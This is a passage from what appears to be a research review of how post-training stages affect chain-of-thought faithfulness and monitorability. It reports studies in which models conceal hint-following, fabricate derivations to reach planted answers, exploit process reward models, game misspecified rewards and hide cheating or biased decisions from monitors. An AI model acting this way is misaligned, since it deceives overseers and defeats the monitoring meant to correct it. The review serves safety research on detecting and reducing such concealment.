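The pretrained model's high concealment rate mostly reflects poor formatting, because the model often rambled, gave its answer before its reasoning or wrote no reasoning. Among the later stages, concealment rose after DPO and then didn't change significantly after RLVR.

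RLVR also made the model follow fewer hints, so the number of concealed cases fell. The rates imply about 163 concealed cases in 2,000 responses after supervised fine-tuning, 171 after DPO and 102 after RLVR. These counts are approximate because the researchers adjusted the concealment rates for answers the model would have chosen anyway.

RLVR also seems to have made the reasoning more useful for resisting the hint. Reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model followed the hint after DPO, but it cut net following from 19% to 7% after RLVR. The finished model was more easily misled than the DPO version when it had to answer at once, but less easily misled when it could reason first.

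The transcripts show that after supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the metadata and openly switched to the planted answer, once adding "I'm not sure why". After DPO, it more often changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or redefined a term so that its working led to the planted answer. After RLVR, it tended to cite another line in the metadata, which gave the question's success rate as 73%. In a blog post on the same experiment, Dhoot reports that this happened in 72% of cases where the model adopted the planted answer, though Claude estimated that figure from the transcripts.

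References to the success rate make the concealment figures hard to interpret. Among chains counted as concealing the hint, 48% still mentioned the metadata after supervised fine-tuning, and 76% did after RLVR. Combined with the concealment rates, these figures imply that the share of hint-following answers that never mentioned the metadata fell from about 22% to 12%. The judge's instructions listed mentioning the metadata as a form of acknowledgement, so some of the labels may be wrong. A monitor might also find such a mention suspicious enough to investigate.

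The researchers describe this as a case study of one model family. A smaller check on 60 graduate-level science questions gave noisier results in the same direction. Because there is only one checkpoint per stage, the results can't show whether concealment rose and fell within RLVR, and a longer RLVR stage might have had a different effect. The results also don't show what RLVR would have done without DPO before it.

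Other work on OLMo 3 is also fairly favourable to RLVR. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three checkpoints of a smaller, non-reasoning version solve addition problems and then swapped their chains of thought. Every checkpoint answered more accurately when given a chain written by the RLVR checkpoint. Checkpoints given the same chain did about equally well, so RLVR had improved how the model wrote reasoning more than how it used it. But the RLVR model often failed to finish longer sums, and Dalton focused on completed answers, which leaves out some of its worst reasoning.

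*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. The score rose through post-training and was highest, at 34.3%, in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had received extra RLVR. The score fell when the developers fine-tuned a reasoning checkpoint into an ordinary chat model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the examples for this step had their reasoning removed. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reduce faithfulness as well as improve it, depending on the examples.

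DPO may do more harm than RLVR in some pipelines. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied a different problem, where models silently depart from their assigned task. In a controlled run, supervised fine-tuning added 8.7 percentage points to its measure of this and DPO added another 11.5, while RLVR had mixed and modest effects in the models tested. If the same is true of unfaithful reasoning, researchers who compare a supervised checkpoint with a finished model could wrongly blame outcome rewards for changes that DPO caused.

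### R1-Zero, R1 and Gemini

DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero look like a natural test of supervising reasoning first, since only R1 began with curated examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes these examples as part of the fix for R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning.

However, the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of those examples. R1's language reward directly affects readability. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, including the best responses from its own earlier checkpoint, and its final round of reinforcement learning added rewards from a model of human preferences. Any of these could have made the reasoning more readable, even if the effect of the initial examples had worn off.

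The comparison also concerns legibility more than faithfulness, and the measured difference in legibility is unreliable because the original R1 test used a faulty host. A better experiment would add the curated examples to R1-Zero's recipe and change nothing else. Hint tests on the OLMo 3 versions that skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO would help show how much those earlier stages matter.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to isolating the effect of a single training stage in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task that invited cheating, and they showed similar levels of suspicion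 that they were being tested.

This suggests that supervised fine-tuning and pretraining can determine much of a model's behaviour, and that later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo it. But none of the tests measured whether the reasoning was faithful. Two models could cheat equally often, with the cheating disclosed in only one model's reasoning. The team also warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

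### Protection or a better starting point?

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, scores rose during outcome training when the model had first been trained on worked examples. If the examples had only raised the starting level, outcome training should have lowered the scores from that higher point, so the examples also changed the direction in which the scores moved. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because every condition used the same eight tasks.

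Across the original 40 tasks, initial and final scores had a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. These correlations don't establish that good initial reasoning survives training, because the task itself affects both scores. A puzzle that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning will tend to score low before and after training, whether or not the initial reasoning has any influence. The experiment with worked examples is stronger evidence because it changes the reasoning while keeping the puzzles the same.

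The most likely explanation is that the examples taught the models a written method that earned more reward than reasoning silently, so outcome training reinforced it. The higher final accuracy supports this. A direct test would be to train the models that had seen worked examples to answer immediately. If they eventually did just as well, the written method would no longer be necessary and CIR would probably start to fall.

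These runs showed no such fall, but they were far shorter than R1-Zero's. On tasks that a model learns to do without written reasoning, longer outcome training could still wear away the habit of writing it out, as it did with some tool habits in *PRIOR*. The experiments support using worked examples before a short run, but they don't show how often a developer would need to repeat the examples during a long one.

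Models also write out their reasoning from habit, not only when they need to. Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 finished models on hints that required some calculation to decode, and found no relationship between how much a model needed written reasoning to decode a hint and how often it disclosed using the hint. Models usually decoded the hint in writing even when they could do it silently. Supervised examples could plausibly teach that habit, but so could other parts of training.

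Worked examples seem less likely to make a model disclose influences that play no part in the written method. The examples in Yu and colleagues' experiment taught the model to rotate grids and count digits, but none showed a model admitting that it had copied an answer. OLMo 3's supervised stage was far larger, with about 2.3 million chains of thought for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yet after the equivalent stage, the 32-billion-parameter model still concealed 43% of the hints it followed.

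Those chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had both been through outcome training. The worked examples came from o3-mini, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Most of this evidence is therefore about imitating the reasoning of outcome-trained models. Reasoning that people wrote or graded step by step might hold up differently.

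## Can rewarding the steps keep the reasoning faithful?

Rewarding correct steps can make a model's reasoning more valid, but there is little evidence that it makes the reasoning more faithful. A process reward model scores only the text, so its scores don't show whether the model being trained used a step to reach its answer. Models can also learn to exploit the scorer, sometimes within a few dozen updates. Four newer methods are designed to improve faithfulness or monitorability directly. They usually improve the measures they target with little loss of accuracy, but it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a long run of further outcome training.

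### How a step gets its score

To build a process reward model, researchers often take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. The scorer reads the question and the steps so far, then estimates the probability q that the latest step is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, turns this probability into a reward with a logarithm:

reward for step t = log q(step t is correct | question, steps 1 to t)

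A step to which the scorer assigns a probability of 100% gets a reward of 0, and a step at 50% gets about −0.69. Because these rewards are added up, two doubtful steps can get a higher total than ten careful ones. Two steps at 70% each total −0.71, while ten steps at 90% each total −1.05.

The first scorers learned from human labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers gave about the same accuracy as rewarding steps, with fewer labels, but that a low trace error required step-level feedback or a reward model that approximated it. The following year, Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels for the steps of model-written solutions. Their scorer was better at picking the best of many solutions than majority voting or a scorer trained on outcomes. This is an easier test than training a model on the scores, because a model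 can't adapt to the scorer's mistakes when its solutions are already written.

Human labels are expensive, so other researchers estimate them automatically. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Math-Shepherd as an early example. In this approach, a model completes each partial solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step.

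### Steps scored by their chance of success

This kind of label measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that use such labels to reward progress, where a step's reward is the change it makes in the chance of success. The table shows these rewards for attempts B and C at the first pencil problem, using invented chances of success that start at 50%.

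| Attempt | Step | Chance of a right answer afterward | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 × 12 = 35 | 20% | −0.3 |
| B | 35 − 6 = 30 | 100% | +0.8 |
| C | 3 × 12 = 36 | 80% | +0.3 |
| C | 36 − 6 = 28 | 0% | −0.8 |

The method credits C's correct multiplication, which ordinary GRPO does not. But B's false subtraction gets the largest reward in the table, because it happens to cancel the earlier slip. B's rewards add up to +0.5 and C's to −0.5. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance of success, so it depends only on the answer. The method is therefore still an outcome reward, though it divides credit between the steps better.

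It therefore shares the outcome reward's main weakness for faithfulness. Once a model can solve a problem without writing anything, its chance of success starts near 100% and no step can improve it. An honest statement of the model's reasons and an irrelevant sentence would both earn nothing.

PRIME, a 2025 method, goes further by using no step labels. Its scorer learns only from final answers, but it scores a solution by summing log-probability ratios, one for each token, and training uses each token's term as that token's reward. These implicit process rewards help distribute credit, but all the information about what counts as good still comes from the answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that a Qwen mathematics model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on five exams, while their own version trained with plain answer checking averaged 48.3%.

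Scorers that learn from outcomes also seem to be worse at judging steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) introduces a method that outperforms earlier methods of this type but still falls short of scorers trained on human step labels. So when a developer reports using a process reward model, it matters how the model was trained, because only a scorer trained on the correctness of steps adds information that the final answers don't contain.

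### How models exploit the scorer

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so flawed steps can become common even if the scorer rarely overrates them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains this with the formula for training with a drift penalty, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward ÷ β). If β is 0.1 and the scorer overrates a flawed step by 0.5, the odds of that step at the end of training would be exp(5), or about 148, times what they would be with an accurate score.

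In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with a process reward model's score as the only feedback. The score rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The researchers attribute about 43% of the reward gain to style. The low accuracy is unsurprising because AIME is very hard for a model this small, but a good scorer would not have given nearly full marks to solutions that were almost all wrong.

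What the model learned depended on the scorer. It wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning when trained with a scorer from Skywork, which estimates the chance of success. It wrote very little when trained with a scorer from Qwen, which looks for the first error, because text without substance contains no errors. The Qwen scorer also kept giving solutions high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

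Tiwari and colleagues then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger Skywork scorer reached only 0.35 with a shorter string, and the Qwen scorer's scores fell. But the Qwen scorer still rewarded near-empty answers during training, so resistance to one kind of attack is little evidence of resistance to another.

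### Minimum scores and other remedies

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, and Cheng and colleagues blame much of the problem on this rule. They instead give the lowest step score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to the steps after that. The next table shows the credit under both rules for an invented solution, before any comparison with other attempts.

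| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Plans an approach | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Considers an alternative | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Makes an error | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| States the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The sum rule reinforces the opening steps of a failed solution. A model could raise its total to 1.8 by stopping after the third step, and Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to think without ever solving the problem. The minimum rule makes the steps before the error less probable and stops the total from growing with the number of steps. But it doesn't entirely remove the incentive to stop early, because the first three steps alone would still score 0.6 instead of −0.9.

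The results are consistent with this explanation. The researchers trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models with 512 attempts per training step. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25. With the minimum rule, it matched the accuracy of answer-checked training in about 30% as many steps, but at step 270, after about 138,000 attempts, the model began to exploit the scorer with empty or irrelevant responses such as "Happy Birthday". These scored highly because the scorer processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow.

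Checking the final answers on a random 10% of the problems prevented this. For their main mathematics model, the mixture averaged 53.3% on five exams, compared with 48.3% for answer checking alone, but nearly all of that advantage came from one exam, AMC 2023. Without that exam, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%. The gains on their other two models were spread more evenly across exams.

Even the mixture was fragile. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked correct. Although accuracy collapsed, not faithfulness, the result shows how much can happen between checkpoints, which they normally saved every 50 steps.

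Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model trained only on process rewards will inevitably exploit them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) disputes this. The researchers repeated the training with a scorer that had learned from another language model's judgments of where the errors were, without human labels or answer keys. Two Qwen mathematics models completed the run with no sign of exploiting it. A scorer of the same design trained on human labels caused the larger of the two to collapse in fewer than 50 updates. However, a general-purpose Qwen model learned to exploit both scorers, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. Exploitation therefore isn't certain within a run of that length, but a longer run might still have produced it.

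Scorers that write out their own checks may work better for training. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained with such a scorer averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 38% for training on true answers and 34.0% for training with a scorer that judged steps directly. Another remedy, used by some of the systems in the 2025 survey, is to give the process reward only when the answer is also correct, so "Happy Birthday" gets no reward. However, an attempt that uses a wrong method but passes the answer check can still receive both rewards.

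### Valid steps that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect scorer would give full marks to all four lines of the second pencil problem, whether the larger or the smaller model wrote them, although the larger model would have answered 10 without them. A scorer that reads only the text can't distinguish the two models, so it can't favour the one that depends on its reasoning.

Rewarding the steps might even discourage honesty. If a model copies an answer from some metadata and says so, the admission isn't a valid step in a proof, and a scorer trained on mathematical correctness would probably mark it down. A derivation invented to reach the same answer could score higher. Penalizing suspicious reasoning with a monitor creates the same kind of pressure, though here it would be unintentional.

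The evidence isn't enough to tell how serious this is. Cheng and colleagues tracked accuracy, response length and repetition, and the other experiments above also measured accuracy or scorer performance, not hint tests or CIR. The CIR reward that Yu and colleagues tried does address dependence directly, but it can also favour dependence on nonsense.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

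Another way to reward the connection between reasoning and output is to measure how much one reveals about the other. In information theory, the mutual information between a chain of thought and an output is the amount that reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide it into two parts. For any property of the output that a monitor cares about, such as whether the code cheats:

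I(output; chain | question) = I(property; chain | question) + I(output; chain | property, question)

The monitor needs the first term on the right. The second covers everything else, such as variable names. A chain must have some mutual information with the output to help the monitor, but it can have plenty and still leave out the cheating. A model could also maximise the total by copying its output into the chain, though the researchers did not see this happen. Copied code might help a monitor spot cheating, but it wouldn't explain why the model cheated.

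They used mutual information as an extra reward during RLVR, together with rewards for the task and for satisfying a monitor, and it helped prevent the reasoning from becoming obfuscated. In October 2026, most of the same team made it a separate training stage in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). For each question, the model writes a group of chains and outputs, and each attempt earns

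reward = (1 ÷ output length) × [log P(output | its own chain) − log(average of P(output | chain) over all chains in the group)]

Every probability also depends on the question. Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. If an attempt's own chain gives its output a probability of 0.9 and the other three chains each give it 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.10. If all four chains give the output a probability of 0.9, the reward is zero, since it makes no difference which chain the model reads. The model therefore learns little from questions on which every attempt ends the same way, even if the reasoning is excellent.

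The method uses no reward for correct answers and no monitor. The reward changes only how the model writes its chain, and training concentrates on the less informative chains in each group. A separate penalty limits how much training can change the outputs that follow a given chain. Without it, the model could raise its score by giving ordinary words private meanings.

In the experiment closest to ordinary outcome training, researchers first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. They rewarded right answers and penalized long responses when every attempt at a question succeeded. An AI judge scored legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the two into one score.

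| Test | Before shortening | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Share of the 200-step loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 56% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 24% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 42% |

The first three columns of scores form a small dose-response curve. Monitorability fell at each checkpoint, and slightly more in the first 100 steps than in the second 100, although each step used only 16 attempts. The length penalty probably caused most of the decline, so the curve is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding correctness alone. The repair stage recovered part of the lost monitorability while keeping 73–82% of the reduction in length.

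Repair left accuracy no lower, without fully restoring what shortening had lost. On AIME, shortening had lowered accuracy from 78% to 59%, and the repaired model reached 64%. The same training left the original model's accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

The second experiment used a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it. After 3,000 updates with the new objective, the share of tasks it cheated on fell from 86% to 27%, and the share it solved properly rose from 11% to 49%. A monitor caught 1% of the cheating before these updates and 37% after. Out of 768 solutions, the number with undetected cheating fell from 654 to about 131.

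Most of that improvement came from a change in behaviour. When the original cheating model wrote code from the repaired model's reasoning, it solved 48% of tasks, compared with 12% when it used its own. The reasoning clearly influenced the code, which a monitor's score alone couldn't establish. But the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating. The method worked better on a model that had learned to hide product defects from customers. Outright denials fell from 56% to 25% of cases, and a monitor detected 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

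There is weaker direct evidence that repair made the answers depend more on the reasoning. The researchers counted chains containing at least one passage that clearly changed the model's chance of giving its final answer. For the shortened model on GPQA, the share was 37% before repair and 42% after, a difference well within the margin of error. They also tested CoT controllability, because a model that can easily control its reasoning could use that ability to hide things. Shortening had roughly doubled controllability, after adjusting for length, and repair did not bring it back down.

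### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues avoid the problem of a score that a model could exploit. They keep the ordinary outcome reward and change how each update adjusts the parameters. CoT Gradient, the method that kept hints visible in their mathematics run, is one of four such changes. Two of the others act on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it computes a new one:

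- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while the algorithm calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but prevents the update from strengthening the direct connection.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in the most harmful direction, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

Jia and colleagues tested all four during outcome training, on the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess. Each made the model mention the guess much more often than the standard update did. Since this could have been a superficial habit, they also tested these models by changing the guess in either the question or the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain affected the answer at least about as much as the question did, whereas with the standard update the question had more effect. This is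 stronger evidence of faithfulness than how often the model mentions the guess, because it shows whether the chain affects the answer.

CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong, and it didn't reduce accuracy in the mathematics run. In the coding experiment, it didn't stop the cheating, but the model now often wrote the list of expected answers in its reasoning as well as in the program. The update mask and FACT had the same effect, but the gradient mask did no better than the standard update.

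None of these methods guarantees faithfulness. After training, the model can still take information directly from the question, and CoT Gradient doesn't prevent this even during training. The two masks need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, so the researchers couldn't use them in the larger mathematics run. CoT Gradient works with standard fast software. Of the four methods, it has the best combination of evidence and practicality, but the largest model the researchers trained had 12 billion parameters.

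### Training models to admit what changed their answers

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model would do if the question were different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a training method. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
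2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten tries to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable.

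This is closer to supervised fine-tuning on corrected examples than to ordinary reinforcement learning. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning alone with the same test, it took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. It also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

Hase and Potts applied the method to released models of up to 235 billion parameters. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method also worked on types of cue that the model hadn't seen in training. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. They suspect that adding a reward for correctness could prevent this, but they didn't combine the method with RLVR, so the idea remains untested.

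A model can't pass by always saying that the cue influenced it, because a false claim leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. But it could pass by stating which answer it would have given without the cue, even if it didn't explain how the cue changed its answer. The training also seems to have taught a fairly specific skill. For cues against an option rather than for one, the monitoring score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary cues. For more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different mineral, predictions improved by only about two points. On some datasets, they improved because the model's answers had become more consistent rather than because its reasoning had become more informative.

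Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, extended this kind of training to open-ended answers and to prompts that encourage deception or deliberate underperformance. They tried three methods on released models. In the first, they gave a copy of the model private instructions to explain the prompt's influence, then trained the original on the copy's screened responses. In the second, a copy with similar instructions supervised each token of the original's own reasoning. The third was reinforcement learning with the following reward, in which the "target behaviour" is whatever the added text encourages.

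| Does the model show the target behaviour? | Reasoning says the added text led to it | Reasoning doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +4 | −2 |
| No | −2 | 0 |

This reward has a serious flaw, because it can favour following a prompt to deceive over ignoring it. A model that follows the prompt gets 4 points if its reasoning discloses the prompt's influence and loses 2 if it doesn't, while a model that ignores the prompt gets 0. If p is the probability of disclosure, following the prompt scores 6p − 2 on average, which is better than ignoring it whenever p is above one third. Training could therefore raise the monitoring score partly by making the model more likely to follow such prompts. The other two methods don't reward the target behaviour in this way.

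All three methods raised the average monitorability score with each of three models and three monitors (27 comparisons), though some gains were tiny and some individual tasks got worse. The largest gain was for a Mistral model after reinforcement learning, from 46 to 76 out of 100. The main results don't include the effect on accuracy.

Fu and colleagues, who are at Yale, also tightened the measurement. The corrected true positive rate from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* is an upper limit on how many of the hint-caused answers a monitor detects, and they derived the matching lower limit. With T for the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and R for the smallest share that the hint must have caused:

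lower limit = (T + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if that is negative

In the worked example from OpenAI's paper, T is 0.60 and R is about 0.71, so the true detection rate could be between 43% and 85%. OpenAI researchers published equivalent limits the same month. Scores based on the lower limit still improved in 26 of the 27 comparisons, so the gains don't depend on the generous version of the measure. But the Yale team say that higher scores aren't proof of better faithfulness.

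### If outcome training continues

Developers could use any of these methods, except the changes to the update, at the end of training to repair the reasoning instead of returning to an earlier checkpoint. The repair would help only until the next round of outcome training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists resistance to later training as an open question, and Hase and Potts leave it to others to combine their method with RLVR.

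The equation for how habits spread suggests that even a small loss of accuracy could add up. Suppose a repaired model admits an influence in 87% of the relevant attempts, those attempts are two points less accurate than the ones that don't admit it, and the learning rate is 0.5 as before. The share of attempts that admit the influence would fall to about 71% after 100 updates and 25% after 300. These figures are invented, but they show why a loss of one or two points, which hardly matters in a finished model, could matter a great deal if developers resume training.

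## What happens when the outcome reward favours the wrong behaviour?

When an outcome reward favours something other than the stated task, models usually learn to earn it without saying so in their reasoning. In most experiments, models rarely disclosed these hacks even at the start, so training mainly increased the number of undisclosed hacks. Models disclose more when a hack requires some reasoning, or when earlier fine-tuning has taught them to admit what influenced them.

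### Two rewards for the same task

Yan and Hewitt trained their pairs of models, one on the intended reward and one on a misspecified reward, on three tasks:

- *Length.* The prompt sets a word limit, but the misspecified reward goes only to answers that exceed it.
- *Judging.* The model divides a preference score between two responses that people liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The prompt asks for a fair judgment, but the misspecified reward is highest when Gemini gets 0.9.
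- *Coding.* The prompt asks for a correct program, but the misspecified reward goes only to programs that pass at least one of ten tests and fail at least one.

They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with three runs for each combination. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the chain of thought but not the output. The table averages results across the three models. The hack score is the corrected g-mean² for spotting hacks, and the reward score is the g-mean² for telling which reward the model was trained on.

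| Task | Steps | Hack rate, intended reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Hack score | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Judging | 250 | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 800 | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | | **5%** | **87%** | **0.13** | **0.17** |

Random guessing would score about 0.25. The monitor failed mainly by missing hacks, flagging only 18% of them on average. Using GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised the average scores by 0.09 and 0.12, but Luna caught no more hacks on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely discussed any bias between Gemini and Claude.

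These scores measure how much the reasoning reveals, not how hard the hacks are to catch. A program that counts words would catch every hack on the length task, but developers can write such a check only for a hack they already know about.

The reasoning failed to help the monitor in two ways. On the length task, it was mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long. On the coding task, it sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". When the gpt-oss models instead drafted the program in their reasoning, the monitor could check the draft and often caught the problem. Whether the models wrote a short phrase or a draft varied from run to run, so the coding scores varied widely.

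The shrinking of the reasoning may itself have helped the model earn the reward. A model that writes code without thinking will often produce a program that passes some tests and fails others, which is what the misspecified reward favours. In that case, the model would have had no plan to disclose in its reasoning.

### Biased loan decisions

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the loan task from the vestigial reasoning argument. Each invented application for a $5,000 loan gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to assess whether the applicant would repay, but the reward followed a hidden rule that favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

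The model learned this rule within about 150 steps and never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, usually in a summary of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

Nationality still changed what the model wrote. One applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model described this in its reasoning as a minor concern when he was listed as Canadian, but as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default when he was listed as American. The researchers then took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality and switched the nationality in the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations did not change. The recommendations therefore depended mostly on the written reasoning, but nationality had already slanted that reasoning. Such reasoning would score well on a test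 of causal importance and badly on a hint test.

A commenter on the post argued that this dependence was temporary. The commenter thought the model used its slanted reasoning as a convenient record of a decision it had already made, and that longer training would teach it to read the nationality directly from the prompt. Arditi agreed that the reasoning served as a record and ran two further tests. After the switch, 75% of recommendations stayed the same when the model could add to the old reasoning, but only 37% did when it had to rewrite the second half. The tests show how readily the model returns to its rule, but neither involved longer training.

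The team also tried rules based on other attributes, and the model learned all but one of them. It still rarely gave the deciding factor as its reason, except when the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income. Mentions of gender rose from about 75% to 98% when gender decided the outcome, but the model could mention an applicant's gender without giving it as a reason.

Arditi and colleagues call the work preliminary. They tested one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. The rules were also simple enough to follow without written steps. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response relied on the deciding factor, and it probably overcounted the responses that did. For example, under the rule that favoured a negative net income, the chat model described small surpluses as dangerously thin and small deficits as negligible. Each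 response cited net income, so the judge counted it as disclosed, but only someone who compared several responses could see that the model treated surpluses and deficits inconsistently.

They also suggest that the model never learned to cite nationality because none of its initial attempts did so, which left training with nothing to reinforce.

### Was disclosure lost, or was it never there?

Yan and Hewitt describe monitorability as degraded, but their scores stayed low throughout training instead of falling from a high level. The reward score could not have started high, because the two models in a pair are identical before the first update. The monitor therefore flags both at the same rate p, and its score is p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

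In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, 90% of which came with a hint to a wrong answer that would earn the reward. Before this training, the model followed about 10% of hints and admitted it in 8% of those cases. Afterwards, it followed more than 99% and admitted it in 11%. The share of all responses that followed a hint without admitting it therefore rose from 9% to 88%.

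This fits the earlier prediction about unrewarded text, unlike the coding experiment by Jia and colleagues, in which disclosure fell rapidly.

Turpin and colleagues also varied the model's starting point before outcome training. They fine-tuned one version on examples of reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had edited to switch openly to the hinted answer because of the hint. They trained another version to ignore hints. Both versions then went through the same outcome training. The results below are for five types of hint that neither set of examples included.

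| Starting model | Admission rate before outcome training | Admission rate after | Undisclosed hacks after, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to admit using hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

After training with the same flawed reward, the original model still rarely admitted using hints, while the model that had first been trained to admit it almost always did. Based on the reported averages, about 1% of the original model's responses both followed a hint and admitted it, compared with nearly 5% after the training in admission. Outcome training therefore had more of these responses to reinforce. Training a model to resist hints had no lasting benefit, because under the flawed reward it soon learned to follow them and was then less likely to admit it.

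These examples taught disclosure directly, so they give stronger evidence about whether supervised reasoning survives outcome training than the experiments with worked puzzle solutions do. The evidence is still limited, because the new hints resembled the old ones and nearly every training question contained a hint, which gave the model good reason to claim every time that a hint had influenced it. Balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model admitted real influence and how often it correctly made no such claim, rose from 68% to 77% during training and then fell to 57%. The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often gave the answer the model would otherwise have chosen, while later ones tended to report only that there was a hint.

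Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small Qwen models on tasks with loopholes, such as mathematics problems whose ID number was the correct answer. They scored a monitor across training checkpoints by F1, which is high only if the monitor catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. On coding tasks, the model was already hacking at the first checkpoint they tested, and the monitor's F1 was below 0.1 from then on. On mathematics, F1 levelled off near 0.7, mainly because the monitor detected errors in the logic.

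Their own detection method, a version of the early-stopping test, worked better. It measures how early in its reasoning the model can earn the reward, since a model that copies an answer needs little of that reasoning. This raised F1 to nearly 1.0 on mathematics and about 0.6 on code. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in similar ways in runs with and without hacking, so a researcher who measured the dose only by KL would not have seen the hacking begin.

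*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) shows the clearest gradual decline in faithfulness. Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to favour one kind of behaviour, such as choosing a small immediate payoff, and then told it to follow written principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to justify its choices. In one case, it reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

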